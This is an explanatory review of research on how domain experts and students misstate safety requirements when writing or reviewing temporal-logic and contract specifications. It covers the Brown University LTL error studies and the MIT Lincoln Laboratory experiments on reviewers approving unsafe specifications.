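# How accurately domain experts translate safety requirements into formal specifications

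## What it means for a formal specification to misstate a requirement

Formal verification uses mathematical proof or exhaustive computer search to show that a system meets its specification. Engineers use it mostly where a failure would be costly or dangerous, as in aircraft software, processors and cryptography. A formal specification states what the system must do, or must never do, in a logic or language with an exact meaning, so that a computer can check the system against it. Requirements start out in ordinary language, so someone has to translate them. If the resulting specification differs from what its author meant, it misstates the requirement, and the computer then checks the system against the wrong one.

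### From a hazard to a proof

In a fenced factory cell, a robot's moving arm could strike somebody. To address this hazard, a safety engineer writes a requirement: "Whenever a person is in the robot cell, the arm is stopped until reset." Someone, possibly the same engineer, translates the requirement into a formula, and a tool then checks the controller's code, or a model of it, against that formula. Writing the requirement and translating it both take human judgment, and only the check is mechanical.

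A verifier takes a formula and a system and computes whether the system satisfies the formula. It never receives the English requirement or the hazard it addresses, so a proof cannot expose errors people made before the verifier ran. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sorting program whose specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A verifier will certify a program that always returns an empty list, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The specification omitted the requirement that the output contain the same items as the input.

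*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes security programs that AI agents wrote and proved in SPARK, a subset of the Ada programming language designed for verification. An agent swapped two fields in the session key calculation for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, but every proof still succeeded. Nobody had specified the order of the fields, so no proof covered it. The opening handshake also appeared to work because it did not depend on that order. The error surfaced only when the first encrypted packet failed against OpenSSH, an independent implementation. An agent wrote the specifications and a human reviewed them, so the case differs from an engineer formalizing their own requirement, but the proofs would not have revealed the error if an engineer had made the same omission.

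Systems engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system satisfies its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification, or the system, is what people wanted. The SSH code passed verification but failed validation. NASA's engineering guidance phrases verification as "Was the end product realized right?" and validation as "Was the right end product realized?"

### The robot cell in temporal logic

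Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is a standard notation for requirements about order and time. Its formulas describe traces. A trace is one possible history of a system, a sequence of states without end, and each state records which basic facts are true at that moment. For the robot these are *person* (somebody is in the cell), *stopped* (the arm is still) and *reset* (an operator is pressing the reset button). Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, a study of how people misunderstand LTL, give the usual meanings of its four operators:

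- G p, "always": p is true now and in every later state.
- F p, "eventually": p is true now or in some later state.
- X p, "next": p is true in the next state.
- p U q, "until": q is true now or in some later state, and p is true in every state before that one.

Many engineers also use a weak until, W. Katoen (2019) notes in a lecture on LTL that p W q means p U q holds or p stays true forever, so q does not have to happen.

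The requirement then becomes G(person → (stopped W reset)), where the arrow means "if, then". Whenever a person is in the cell, the arm must be stopped from that state until a reset, or forever if no reset comes. *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, a reference page of specification patterns (formulas with blanks to fill in and predefined meanings), lists a logically equivalent formula as "Universality, After Q until R".

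Each of four small changes makes the formula misstate the requirement, and one short trace is enough to show each error. In the table, square brackets enclose the facts that are true in a state. Empty brackets mean that no signal is on and the arm is moving. The last state repeats forever.

| Faulty version | Trace | Intended formula | Faulty version |
|---|---|---|---|
| person → (stopped W reset) | [ ], [person], [ ] | violated | satisfied |
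| G(person → (stopped U reset)) | [person, stopped], [stopped] | satisfied | violated |
| G(person → F stopped) | [person], [person], [person, stopped] | violated | satisfied |
| G(person → (stopped W reset)), with a *person* signal that can never be true | [ ], while somebody stands in the cell | violated, if the signal worked | satisfied |

Without G, the formula applies only to the first moment. If the cell is empty at start-up, the formula lets the arm move near anyone who enters later. Such a specification is too weak because it allows behaviour that its author meant to forbid. The version with F is also too weak. An arm that has kept moving for an hour beside a person has not yet violated it, because the arm may still stop later, so no finite recording of the cell could show a violation. This version also lets the arm start again a moment after stopping, without a reset.

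Writing U instead of W is the opposite error and makes the specification too strong, so that it forbids behaviour its author meant to allow. A verifier would report a fault if a person entered, the arm stopped and nobody ever pressed reset, even though that is perfectly safe. The consequences are worse if a tool generates the controller from the formula and the controller can trigger a reset, because the easiest way to satisfy the formula may then be for the robot to reset itself.

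For the last row, suppose the designer defined *person* as "gate open and gate latched", which the latch makes impossible. The "if" part is then never true, so the formula places no constraint on the system. A specification that holds for a trivial reason like this is vacuous. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) uses the term "antecedent failure" for the simplest case, in which the condition before the arrow can never hold in the system being checked. In *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*, Kupferman and Vardi (2003) conclude that engineers should suspect an error even when a check succeeds.

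Software can check for vacuity automatically. If every run begins with an empty cell, the check would also catch the missing G, because without G the formula applies only to the first moment, when *person* is false. The check examines only the model, so it will miss a dead sensor if the signal comes on correctly in the model. People also disagree about what should count as vacuous in formulas more complex than a simple if-then. *Robust Vacuity* shows that, under one well-known definition, changing an irrelevant part of the model can change the result.

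### Contracts for pieces of code

Temporal formulas suit systems that keep running, but for a single piece of code, engineers more often write a contract. The precondition P is what must hold before the code runs, and the postcondition Q is what the code guarantees when it finishes. Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Type-checking*, write this as one statement about a program C with input x and output y: if P(x) holds and y = C(x), then Q(x, y) holds. In Dafny, a programming language with its own verifier, P is marked with *requires* and Q with *ensures*, and the verifier tries to prove automatically that the code meets them. In Lean, a proof assistant, a person or an AI system states the contract as a theorem and supplies a proof, and Lean checks every step.

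Contracts, like temporal formulas, can be too weak, too strong or vacuous. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), which has language models write specifications for programming-contest problems, describes a specification that should have required two numbers to have no common factor greater than 1. It required only that they not both be even, so it accepted 3 and 6. On another problem, a different model wrote a condition so elaborate that it rejected correct answers.

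A contract does not constrain what a program does on inputs that the precondition excludes, so a precondition that is too strong makes the contract as a whole too weak. If no input meets the precondition, every program satisfies the contract.

### When the English has several fair readings

Often the requirement itself is ambiguous, whereas in the faulty versions above the author's meaning was clear and the formula failed to match it. *LTLGuard* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "every request is followed by a grant", which can mean a grant in the same step, in the next step or at some strictly later time. The paper's experiments include a sentence closer to safety work, "The system shall eventually reach a safe state." A language model translated it as F safe, which a system satisfies by being safe once. The expected answer was GF safe, which requires the system to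 be safe infinitely often. An engineer might well have meant FG safe, which requires the system to reach a safe state and stay there.

Ambiguous grammar can also lead to errors. In *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic*, Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues (2026) work in STL, a relative of LTL that handles numerical signals and time intervals. Their example is the robot instruction "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A." The robot may drive through A on its way to B if "while avoiding A" applies only to reaching C, but not if it applies to the whole instruction. Gordon, in *Linguistic Theories Coincide with Misformalization in Temporal Logic*, points to sentences such as "The door will open when you approach", which can state a rule for all time or describe a single occasion, in which case leaving out G is not a mistake.

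Numerical requirements can also be ambiguous. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes a temperature range from 33°C to 40°C, for which one formula includes both endpoints, another excludes both, and a third includes only the upper one. The paper warns that a translator may choose one reading without telling anyone. It proposes having a translator formalize the same sentence several times and flagging the sentence if the results disagree. This method will miss any ambiguity that the translator resolves the same way every time.

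The robot requirement has the same problem. If somebody presses reset while a person is still inside, G(person → (stopped W reset)) lets the arm move for as long as the button stays down, because reset immediately ends the obligation to stay stopped. Taken literally, "until reset" allows this. An engineer who meant a reset with the cell empty needs G(person → (stopped W (reset ∧ ¬person))), where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The formula also requires the arm to already be stopped in the state where the person appears. No real arm stops instantly, and G(person → X(stopped W reset)) would give it one step to do so. Deciding whether that is acceptable takes knowledge of the machine, specifically how long a step lasts and how far the arm travels in it.

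### Four ways to decide that a specification is wrong

Counting misstatements requires a rule for recognizing them. Researchers compare a specification with a reference, try it on example traces, run executable tests on it or ask its author.

A reference specification is one that the researchers treat as correct. Greenman and colleagues accepted any formula logically equivalent to their own. A program can always determine whether two LTL formulas are equivalent, but no general procedure exists for the richer statements that Lean allows, and Nair and colleagues treat a failed search for an equivalence proof as inconclusive. An equivalent formula does not prove that its writer understood the logic. As Greenman and colleagues point out, (x U y) ∧ F(y) is equivalent to x U y, yet somebody who adds F(y) probably does not realize that U already guarantees it.

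The bigger weakness is that a reference allows only one reading of a requirement. Andresel and colleagues ran their translation tool on 36 difficult sentences, after removing near-duplicates from the examples it could consult. The same formulas scored 50.0% when only the expert's reading counted and 63.9% when other plausible readings did too, a difference of five sentences. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) instead uses an exact-match score that requires every reading the requirement admits. That suits a translator meant to expose ambiguity, but it would fail an engineer who wrote down only the reading they meant.

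A specification can be checked against traces, without a reference formula. Somebody labels a few traces as acceptable or unacceptable, and a program checks whether the specification classifies them the same way. Alternatively, the author can look at behaviour that the specification allows. Fushimi and colleagues propose showing people a candidate robot path for each reading, so that they can recognise the unwanted reading when its path goes straight through region A. Checking traces doesn't require the author to use logic, which is an advantage with domain experts. But it can only reveal errors that affect the chosen traces. If somebody presses reset after every entry in every example, U and W give identical verdicts, and the check misses that one was swapped for the other.

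Executable tests can check contracts much as traces check temporal formulas. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, describes testing whether a postcondition accepts correct outputs and rejects deliberately altered ones. Such tests can be more accurate than expert judgment. In one Dafny contract for finding the common elements of two lists, the postcondition required that every item in the result occur in both lists and that no item appear twice. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but automated checks showed that an empty result satisfies it.

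However, tests cover only a finite number of cases, and the altered outputs have to resemble mistakes that people actually make. Nair and colleagues deliberately built a contract that accepted all the correct outputs and rejected all the wrong ones, even though its precondition admitted none of the inputs it was supposed to handle. Philipp reports an encryption routine that passed its standard test data for the smallest setting but was wrong for the larger ones. Whoever writes down a test's expected output also has to choose one reading of the requirement. Lahiri notes that a program asked to "remove duplicates" from 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could reasonably return either 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1, 3, 4.

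Lahiri argues that the user is the only oracle for the correctness of a specification. This seems right for a person's own requirement, because a reference, a labelled trace or a test only records what someone took the requirement to mean. The requirement's author knows what was meant, but asking them to check the formula works only if they read it correctly. Someone who believes that U (strong until) means W (weak until) will write U and then approve it on rereading.

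Knowing the requirement may make it harder to notice that a formula misstates it, because a reader who expects to find the requirement in the formula is inclined to see it there. Amster and colleagues tested a similar effect with language models. One model described a specification in plain English, and another compared that description with the requirement. When the first model could also see the requirement, the pair became worse at telling faithful specifications from faulty ones, by 0.8 to 3.0 percentage points depending on the language. The effect was small, and the test does not show whether it occurs in people.

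### Writing, reading and two kinds of expert

Writing a specification and reading one are different skills. Greenman and colleagues separately tested writing formulas, reading them, and judging whether a given trace satisfies one, and found writing the most error-prone. The kinds of error also differed. For example, some people took p U q to require that p become false once q is true, a mistake that appeared when they read formulas and judged traces but never in the formulas they wrote. So a good score in writing or reading is weak evidence of skill in the other, and a safety engineer may need both, writing to state the requirement and reading to review what a colleague or a machine has produced.

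Trained people also misread LTL. The Brown University study began after two of its researchers attended a research talk on robot planning whose short introduction to LTL contained a mistake. Neither the speaker, a roboticist, nor the audience noticed it.

Expertise also comes in two kinds. A domain expert knows the system and its hazards, such as whether a person inside the cell can reach the reset button or how far the arm coasts after a stop command. A formal-methods expert knows that U requires a reset to happen eventually and W does not. Some people are both, but studies rarely recruit them. Of the 29 researchers whom Greenman and colleagues surveyed, 22 worked at least partly in formal methods and three in robotics. They translated sentences about coloured lights on a panel, a task in which knowing about hazards doesn't help.

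The participants were also translating sentences that someone else had written. If a participant chooses a fair but unintended reading, the result is recorded as an error or, at best, a "reasonable variant". Engineers formalizing their own requirements cannot make this mistake, because they know which reading they meant, but they can still forget a G operator.

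## Writing temporal logic from English: the Brown University studies

Between 2020 and 2022, Greenman and colleagues ran four rounds of tests to find out how often people leave out a G and what other mistakes they make. Three rounds tested students in an applied logic course that one of the team taught. The other tested researchers who had worked with or studied LTL before.

### Four rounds and three tasks

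The researchers used Round 1 to find good questions. Ninety students answered questions their classmates had written, and software called Quizius favoured the ones that produced disagreement. This kept the study from testing only the difficulties that teachers expect. After nearly 1,800 answers, they kept the questions that had drawn the most revealing mistakes, tidied the wording and built the later rounds from them.

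In Round 2, 57 students answered 19 questions after four lectures on LTL, a lab and two assignments. They wrote formulas for five English sentences, explained five formulas in English, and judged in nine cases whether a trace satisfied a formula. The 29 researchers in Round 3 were unpaid, so each got a shorter, random selection of two writing, three reading and four trace questions. In Round 4, 11 students from a later year answered 19 questions while explaining their reasoning aloud. The English sentences described a panel of coloured lights or, in Round 4, a locomotive with an engine, a door and a headlight.

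| Round | Writing: wrong answers | Reading: wrong answers | Traces: answers showing a specific misunderstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (57 students) | 47% of 285 | 23% of 285 | 64 of 513 |
| 3 (29 researchers) | 28% of 58 | 15% of 87 | 4 of 116 |
| 4 (11 students) | 47% of 55 | 24% of 55 | 14 of 99 |

In every round, people got about twice as many answers wrong when writing as when reading. The last column counts only answers that point to a particular misunderstanding, because the paper gives no overall error rate for traces. Even so, people seem to have been much better at judging a single trace than at writing a formula that covers all of them.

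### What the wrong formulas would allow

Two of the researchers sorted the incorrect formulas by cause and built a catalogue of errors. As a final test, they independently labelled 28 formulas and agreed very closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect). The participants wrote about lights and locomotives, but the same errors would make formal safety requirements incorrect.

The most common error was a missing "always" operator (G). It appeared in 47 formulas in Round 2, 7 in Round 3 and 10 in Round 4, and at least once on every writing question in every round. Sometimes the missing G belongs inside the formula, as in one pattern from the catalogue where the right answer is G(x → G y) and the participant writes G(x → y). Suppose an engineer wants a fuel valve to stay shut once a gas alarm has sounded. G(alarm → G shut) requires that, but G(alarm → shut) lets the valve reopen as soon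 as the alarm stops, even if there is still gas in the room. A vacuity check would not catch this error, because the alarm does sound and the valve does shut.

Other formulas left out facts that the writer took for granted. To require the red light to be on in exactly one state, one researcher wrote F(red ∧ X(G ¬red)), which means that at some point red is on and from the next state it is off for good. But this formula allows red to be on any number of times before that point. If a radiotherapy machine must deliver a dose exactly once, F(dose ∧ X(G ¬dose)) lets it deliver ten doses, provided it eventually stops. The correct formula, ¬dose U (dose ∧ X(G ¬dose)), also rules out any earlier dose. Greenman and colleagues think people read F as referring to the first time something happens, and they found the same assumption in a published robotics paper. Some students also assumed that a light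 keeps its state unless the formula changes it, but in LTL anything the formula doesn't mention can change.

A formula can also apply a condition at the wrong moment. The catalogue's example is (x U y) ∧ F z in place of x U (y ∧ F z). Suppose a furnace must stay locked until it is cool and must then be inspected. The correct formula is locked U (cool ∧ F inspected). The misplaced bracket in (locked U cool) ∧ F inspected still requires an inspection, but allows it while the furnace is still hot.

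"Until" caused the most trouble when people read formulas or judged traces. Half of the students in Round 2, nine of the eleven in Round 4, and two researchers treated p U q as satisfied even if q never happens, which is the meaning of W (weak until). Only two written formulas showed this mistake, but the writing task was unlikely to reveal it, because someone who misunderstood U this way could add a redundant F q to p U q and still have a correct formula.

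The belief that p must stop holding once q holds fits some English sentences. *Eventually, Understanding*, a later talk by Prasad, Greenman and colleagues about this research, gives the example "The robot's motor is always on until it reaches the destination." Most listeners would expect the motor to stop on arrival, but on U dest allows it to keep running. The intended formula is on U (¬on ∧ dest). However, "until" doesn't always imply such a change in English, since a robot that "won't leave the dock until its battery is full" need not leave as soon as it is charged.

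In written formulas, the typical mistake with "until" was an extra operator, such as the G in G(red) U ¬red. The same mistake for the robot cell, G(stopped) U reset, would require the arm to stay still forever, even after a reset, unless somebody was already pressing the reset button at the start. A verifier checking this overly strong formula would report a fault at the first normal restart.

The paper incorrectly calls this formula, G(red) U ¬red, unsatisfiable. Under the paper's own definition of U, any trace that begins with red off satisfies it, because the "until" is fulfilled at once. The paper also wrongly explains F(red → X(G ¬red)) as requiring red to stay off after some red state. A single moment with red off is enough to satisfy that formula, because the "if" part is then false. An engineer who wrote F(fault → G off) to guarantee a shutdown would have the same problem, because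 any moment without a fault satisfies it. These mistakes don't affect the error rates, but they show that specialists can also misread short formulas.

### How much the error rates depend on the test

Some of the "wrong" answers were fair readings of ambiguous English. For "Blue will turn on", the Brown team expected F blue, meaning that blue is on now or later. Some students wrote ¬blue ∧ F blue, because a light can only turn on if it is off. The team marked such answers incorrect and then tagged them as reasonable variants, so they count in the error rates. Without the 18 variants in Round 2, that round's error rate falls from 47% to about 41%. After the team reworded the questions, only one variant appeared in Round 3 and none in Round 4, so this kind of ambiguity explains little of the 28% error rate among researchers in Round 3 and none of the 47% in Round 4.

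The tag may still miss subtler effects of English. *Data for Linguistic Theories Coincide with Misformalization in Temporal Logic* (2025), the dataset behind Gordon's paper, re-examines the wrong formulas from Rounds 3 and 4 and marks where ordinary conventions of speech could have misled the writer.

There is also evidence that the logic causes more of the trouble than the English does. In *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, Prasad, Austen and colleagues gave three of the writing prompts to 50 crowdworkers without assuming any knowledge of LTL. The crowdworkers never saw a formula. They accepted or rejected traces, and software discarded candidate formulas that conflicted with their choices. They reached the right formula 56% of the time, while the LTL-trained people in the original study had written a correct one for the same prompts 43%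 of the time. The crowdworkers had an advantage because the right formula was always among the three to nine candidates, and the difference was statistically clear only for the "exactly one state" prompt. Still, people who did not know the logic could often tell which behaviour a sentence allowed.

The 28% error rate for researchers comes from only 58 answers, two from each person. About 16 were wrong, which is compatible with a true rate of roughly 18% to 40%. The questions were chosen because they had produced misconceptions in Round 1, so all the figures describe sentences known to be tricky rather than typical requirements.

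Notation also contributed to the errors. The software used in Round 2 wrote X as *after*, and some students put the word between two clauses, as in English. The software treated the space before *after* as "and", so it accepted the formula but gave it a different meaning. The board that maintains Alloy, the modelling language the software builds on, agreed to change this rule. Students in Round 4 used *next_state* instead and still got 47% of their formulas wrong.

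Students in Round 2 could check whether a formula was grammatical but were not supposed to check what it meant. An engineer would normally run the formula against a model of the system, which would often expose a formula that is too strong, because the verifier would flag behaviour the engineer considers fine. A formula that is too weak may pass, as the valve and radiotherapy examples would if the system happened to behave correctly or had the same fault as the formula.

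Many of the students had work experience or job offers, so they are a reasonable stand-in for engineers who have recently learned LTL. But they earned credit whether or not their answers were right. Safety engineers have more at stake and know what their requirements mean, so they should make fewer errors. However, real requirements are also longer than these one-line prompts, which should raise the error rate. The study can't show which effect is larger.

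### Separating slips from misconceptions

A wrong formula does not show why its writer made the mistake. They may have misread the sentence, missed a bracket or held a false belief about what an operator means. Greenman and colleagues call only the false belief a misconception. Writers may catch the other two errors by rereading, but not a misconception.

Round 4 was meant to tell the two apart. In a 25-minute video call, each student explained the reasoning behind every answer. If a student was unsure what an operator meant, the researcher asked them to give the possible meanings, choose one, and continue with it. When an answer was wrong, the researcher therefore knew which meaning the student had assumed.

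For example, some people in Round 2 judged the plain formula *red* to hold on a trace where red was off at first and came on later. They might have believed that "eventually" was implied, or that a trace may skip its opening states before the formula applies. Nobody in Round 4 gave the second explanation, but that round had only two errors of this type, so the evidence is weak.

The researchers in Round 3 did not explain their answers, so nobody knows how many of their errors were slips. This gap matters here because the researchers resemble working formal-methods experts more closely than the students do.

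### Finite traces and new kinds of error

Standard LTL describes infinite traces, but a flight recording or a delivery mission ends. A variant called LTLf uses the same operators on finite traces. In LTLf, G requires a formula to hold until the end of the trace, F requires it to hold at some point before the end, and X requires that a next state exists. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues collected more than 3,000 answers in five datasets for a 2024 follow-up, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*. The first three groups in the table worked with both logics, and the last two worked with LTL only.

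| Group | Writing: wrong | Reading: wrong | Traces: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 British university students, 2023 | 21% | 16% | 2% |
| 18 British university students, 2024 | 25% | 16% | 3% |
| 24 researchers at or connected with an LTLf symposium | 34% | 20% | 8% |
| 31 American embedded-systems students, before a lecture on LTL | 66% | 48% | 27% |
| 24 students in the same course, after the lecture | 63% | 39% | 20% |

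Writing was again the hardest task for every group. Comparisons between groups are less reliable because the questions differed. The second American questionnaire, for instance, was harder than the first, so the small improvement probably understates what the students learned.

The researchers did worse than the British students but had less preparation. The students had just attended lectures on both logics and answered the questions as homework. The symposium participants had 15 minutes and no introduction to the rules of LTLf, and only 11 said they knew it. Most writing questions also asked for both an LTL and an LTLf version of the same sentence, so one misunderstanding could count twice. The "exactly once" error, for example, appeared in 24 answers from 14 people. Eight of those answers came from the symposium group, so experts were still making the radiotherapy mistake.

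The table omits a result that gives context for the 47%. The 2023 British group had first taken the original LTL questionnaire, after a single lecture, and got 92% of all answers right, compared with about three quarters in Round 2 of the original study. The British students had chosen a course on building autonomous agents from temporal specifications, which may explain their interest and skill. The error rate depends heavily on who is writing and how they learned the logic.

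The follow-up also added six types of error to the catalogue. Two of them concern the end of a trace:

- **Wrong length.** People required too many or too few states, often by forgetting that X fails in the last one. A monitor checking G(brake → X slowing) on a recording would report a violation if the recording stopped just as the driver braked.
- **A last state that does not exist.** Asked for an LTL formula meaning that green is on in the final state, six answers gave F(G green) instead of answering that LTL cannot express this. The formula is right for finite traces, but in standard LTL it means that green eventually stays on forever. An engineer moving the other way could be badly misled. Checked against a finite recording, FG safe passes whenever the last state is safe, however dangerous the rest was.

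The other four can occur in either logic. One is leaving the states before the last event unrestricted, which the original study had classified under unstated facts. In another, people expected one X to cover every state up to the one it points to. For "Red cannot stay on for 3 states in a row", eleven answers were G(¬X(X(X red))). If red stands for a heater, this formula is too weak because it lets the heater run for the first three steps, which the requirement forbids, and too strong because it bans the heater from ever running after that.

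The remaining two types of error were rare. Two people wrote G(blue ∧ X(¬blue)) for a light that alternates, apparently expecting G to apply to every second state. No trace satisfies this formula, so a verifier would reject any system and the mistake would soon be noticed. Others treated the two sides of U as if they applied to separate parts of the trace. Two answers used F(blue) U F(blue) to express that blue is on in at least two states, but a trace with only one blue state also satisfies that formula.

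### The LTL Tutor

*A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes a free website for practising LTL that uses the catalogue. The tutor generates a random formula and translates it into English by fixed rules, and the learner picks the matching formula from a list. The wrong options come from applying known misconceptions to the right answer. For G(engine → F headlight), one option drops the G and another drops the F, so a wrong choice suggests what the learner misunderstands. In other exercises, learners judge whether a trace satisfies a formula.

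After a wrong answer, the tutor shows a trace that satisfies either the chosen formula or the correct one, but not both. It tracks which misconceptions the learner is likely to hold, giving more weight to recent mistakes, and generates more questions about them. Once a learner has made five mistakes, it also explains the most likely misconception and why it is wrong.

By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions and got 23% of them wrong. A missing "always" was again the most common error, at 29% of wrong answers, followed by unstated facts at 24%. These figures support the original ranking, but the 23% is not comparable with the 47% for writing, because learners choose a formula instead of composing one. Some of the tutor's English is hard to follow. It translates F(n → G z) as "Eventually, globally, z holds is necessary for n holds", which could confuse someone who knows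 the logic well.

The belief that U means W was common in the surveys, but it is not among the tutor's three most frequent errors. This may be because of how the tutor represents the belief. It rewrites α U β as (α U β) ∧ F β, which is equivalent, so the rule can never produce a wrong option for the learner to choose.

The paper reports no measured learning gain from the tutor. In the later talk, Prasad and colleagues examine whether the tutor works using a statistical model that relates the chance of a correct answer to the number of questions a learner has answered, allowing for differences between students and between formulas. Without a comparison group, such a model cannot separate the tutor's effect from that of a course the students are taking at the same time. It also does not measure whether practice at choosing formulas carries over to writing them, the task on which people made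 the most mistakes.

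## Checking whether a specification is safe: the MIT Lincoln Laboratory experiments

A domain expert who cannot write temporal logic may still have to approve a formula produced by a formal-methods expert, a language model or a program that learns rules from recorded behaviour. Approval may be harder than the Brown University results suggest. People there made about half as many errors reading formulas as writing them, but the readers only had to put a formula into English. An engineer who approves a specification must decide whether every behaviour it allows is acceptable. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, have tested how well people do this.

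### Reading signal temporal logic aloud

The experiments used signal temporal logic (STL), which adds measured quantities and time limits to the operators of LTL. The formula G[0 s, 30 s](distance > 1 m) means "at every moment from 0 to 30 seconds, the distance is more than 1 metre". If F replaced G, the distance would have to exceed 1 metre for at least one moment in that period.

Because such formulas are easy to put into words, researchers often call STL interpretable. *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), for example, gives interpretability as a reason for choosing STL. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) looked for evidence behind such claims in papers on temporal logic from 2012 to 2022 that mentioned interpretability or similar ideas. They found 25 relevant papers. Three cited social-science research in support of their methods.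 None had asked anyone except the authors to interpret the resulting specifications.

One formula they quote from this literature means roughly that either z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to 491 and the speed along y is at least 3.31 from 473 to 490, or z does not stay below 1.69 and y falls below 10.54 at some time from 473 to 491. Each part is in plain English, but it is hard to tell what the system may do.

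### Capture the flag

Siu and colleagues asked 62 adults to judge specifications for a simple version of capture the flag. On a grid, the blue team's robots must fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red robots, which never move. Each participant saw a map and an STL specification for blue's plans, and chose one of three answers:

- Valid: every plan that satisfies the specification wins.
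- Invalid because no plan can satisfy the specification.
- Invalid because some plan satisfies the specification and still loses.

Suppose a specification requires blue to fetch the flag and return within 20 steps but leaves out the red robots. It is too weak, because blue could satisfy it and still run into one. If it instead required blue to reach a flag ten squares away in two steps, it would be too strong, because no plan could satisfy it. The experiment did not test milder cases of excessive strength, since a specification that rules out only some winning plans still counts as valid.

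Most participants were volunteers from the general public. The researchers also emailed formal-methods research groups, and 13 participants rated their familiarity with formal methods at 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers lowered some ratings after reading participants' explanations, because a few had counted everyday arithmetic as formal logic. Everyone worked through an introduction to the game and notation, with practice questions and feedback, then judged 30 cases. They earned more for each correct answer.

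On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing evenly among the three answers would give 33%, but answering "valid" every time would have given about 50%, because half of the specifications were valid. The average score was slightly below that, although participants caught some faulty specifications and someone who always answered "valid" would have caught none.

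### The bias towards approval

More often than not, participants correctly judged valid specifications but misjudged those that allowed a loss. The gap between right and wrong answers was large in both cases (0.82 and 1.12 standard deviations). Siu and colleagues suggest that participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. They also cite psychological research showing that people take longer to process negative information and tend to avoid the effort.

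The task may explain part of the bias. A single losing plan proves that a specification is unsafe, but someone who searches for one and fails will naturally answer "valid", even if they have no inclination to trust the specification. Whatever the cause, the danger is that the reviewer approves a formula that is too weak.

A milder form of the bias appears in the Brown University data. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the questions about whether a trace satisfies an LTL formula and found that people did better overall but had more trouble recognising traces that did not satisfy the formula. Programmers show a similar pattern when reviewing machine-written code assertions. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports 74% accuracy on correct assertions and 49% on incorrect ones.

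Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether their answers were correct. Across all 62 participants, confidence was higher for correct answers, but by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The 13 people familiar with formal methods were very confident, and not measurably less so when they were wrong, although the experiment could have missed a modest drop in so small a group. They had some reason for confidence, since scores rose with familiarity, but the relationship was weak (a rank correlation of 0.28).

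Participants saw some specifications as raw STL, some as decision trees and some as English text that put each condition on its own line and used indentation to show nesting. They tended to prefer the text, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the three formats. Unfamiliar symbols therefore cannot be the only difficulty, and people also struggled to work out which plans a set of conditions permits together. When a team translates a formula back into English for a domain expert to approve, the expert may spot a wrong number or a missing condition, but still has to work out what the conditions jointly allow.

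Accuracy fell slightly, but not significantly, as formulas became longer and more deeply nested. The formulas had only 17 to 49 symbols, and Siu told MIT News (2023) that they were "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system".

### Making people show their work

If reviewers stop at the first winning plan, asking them to look for losing ones should help. In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried this using active learning, a method from education in which students work through a problem instead of only reading about it. In their game, a robot has 30 steps to reach a goal without coming within one square of any stationary opponent. For each of ten specifications, participants answered either that the robot always wins or that it could lose.

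This time the researchers showed participants only formulas. According to Hurley and colleagues, earlier experiments suggested that English wording encourages people to reason as they do in conversation rather than logically.

Fifty-five people completed the experiment, again mostly members of the public. Four explained their thinking aloud, and the researchers left their scores out of the comparison. The other 51 worked under one of three conditions. The control group only judged each specification. Another group had to draw example paths on the map before answering. To answer "always wins", they drew three winning paths that satisfied the specification, and to answer "could lose", they drew one losing path that satisfied it. The feedback group did the same, but software checked every path against the formula and rejected any that violated it. After three rejections in a row, participants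 could give up on the question and guess, and the researchers scored the guess as wrong.

| Condition | People | Gave up on the experiment | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging only | 17 | 4 | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing paths, no feedback | 18 | 3 | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing paths, with feedback | 16 | 1 | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65% ± 15%. Every group beat the 50% expected from guessing, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Drawing paths roughly doubled the time people took without clearly improving their accuracy. The accuracy and time figures exclude the eight people who gave up, whom the researchers identified afterwards from signs such as spending less than a minute per question.

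The experiment was too small to rule out a benefit from drawing paths. With about 15 people left in each group, the difference between the feedback and control groups is compatible with anything from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 16. The experiment also covered only one session, whereas much of the classroom research that finds benefits from active learning follows students for a semester or longer.

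The paths help explain the small difference. In the group without feedback, 34% of the paths violated the specification they were supposed to satisfy. When a specification was unsafe, people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn paths that satisfied it than people who rejected it. They had found winning plans and treated them as proof that the specification was safe. Some people who correctly rejected an unsafe specification had drawn a path that it forbids, so they gave the right answer for a wrong reason.

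Feedback should have prevented people from rejecting valid specifications, because the answer "could lose" required them to draw a losing path that satisfied the specification, and a valid specification has none. If the software enforced this requirement as described, every error in the feedback group, apart from eight questions on which people gave up, was an approval of an unsafe specification, for which three good examples were too easy to find.

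Across the 2024 experiment, however, accuracy did not differ significantly between valid and invalid specifications, so the strong bias seen in 2023 did not clearly recur. Familiarity with formal methods made no significant difference either, but only seven participants rated their familiarity above 3 out of 5.

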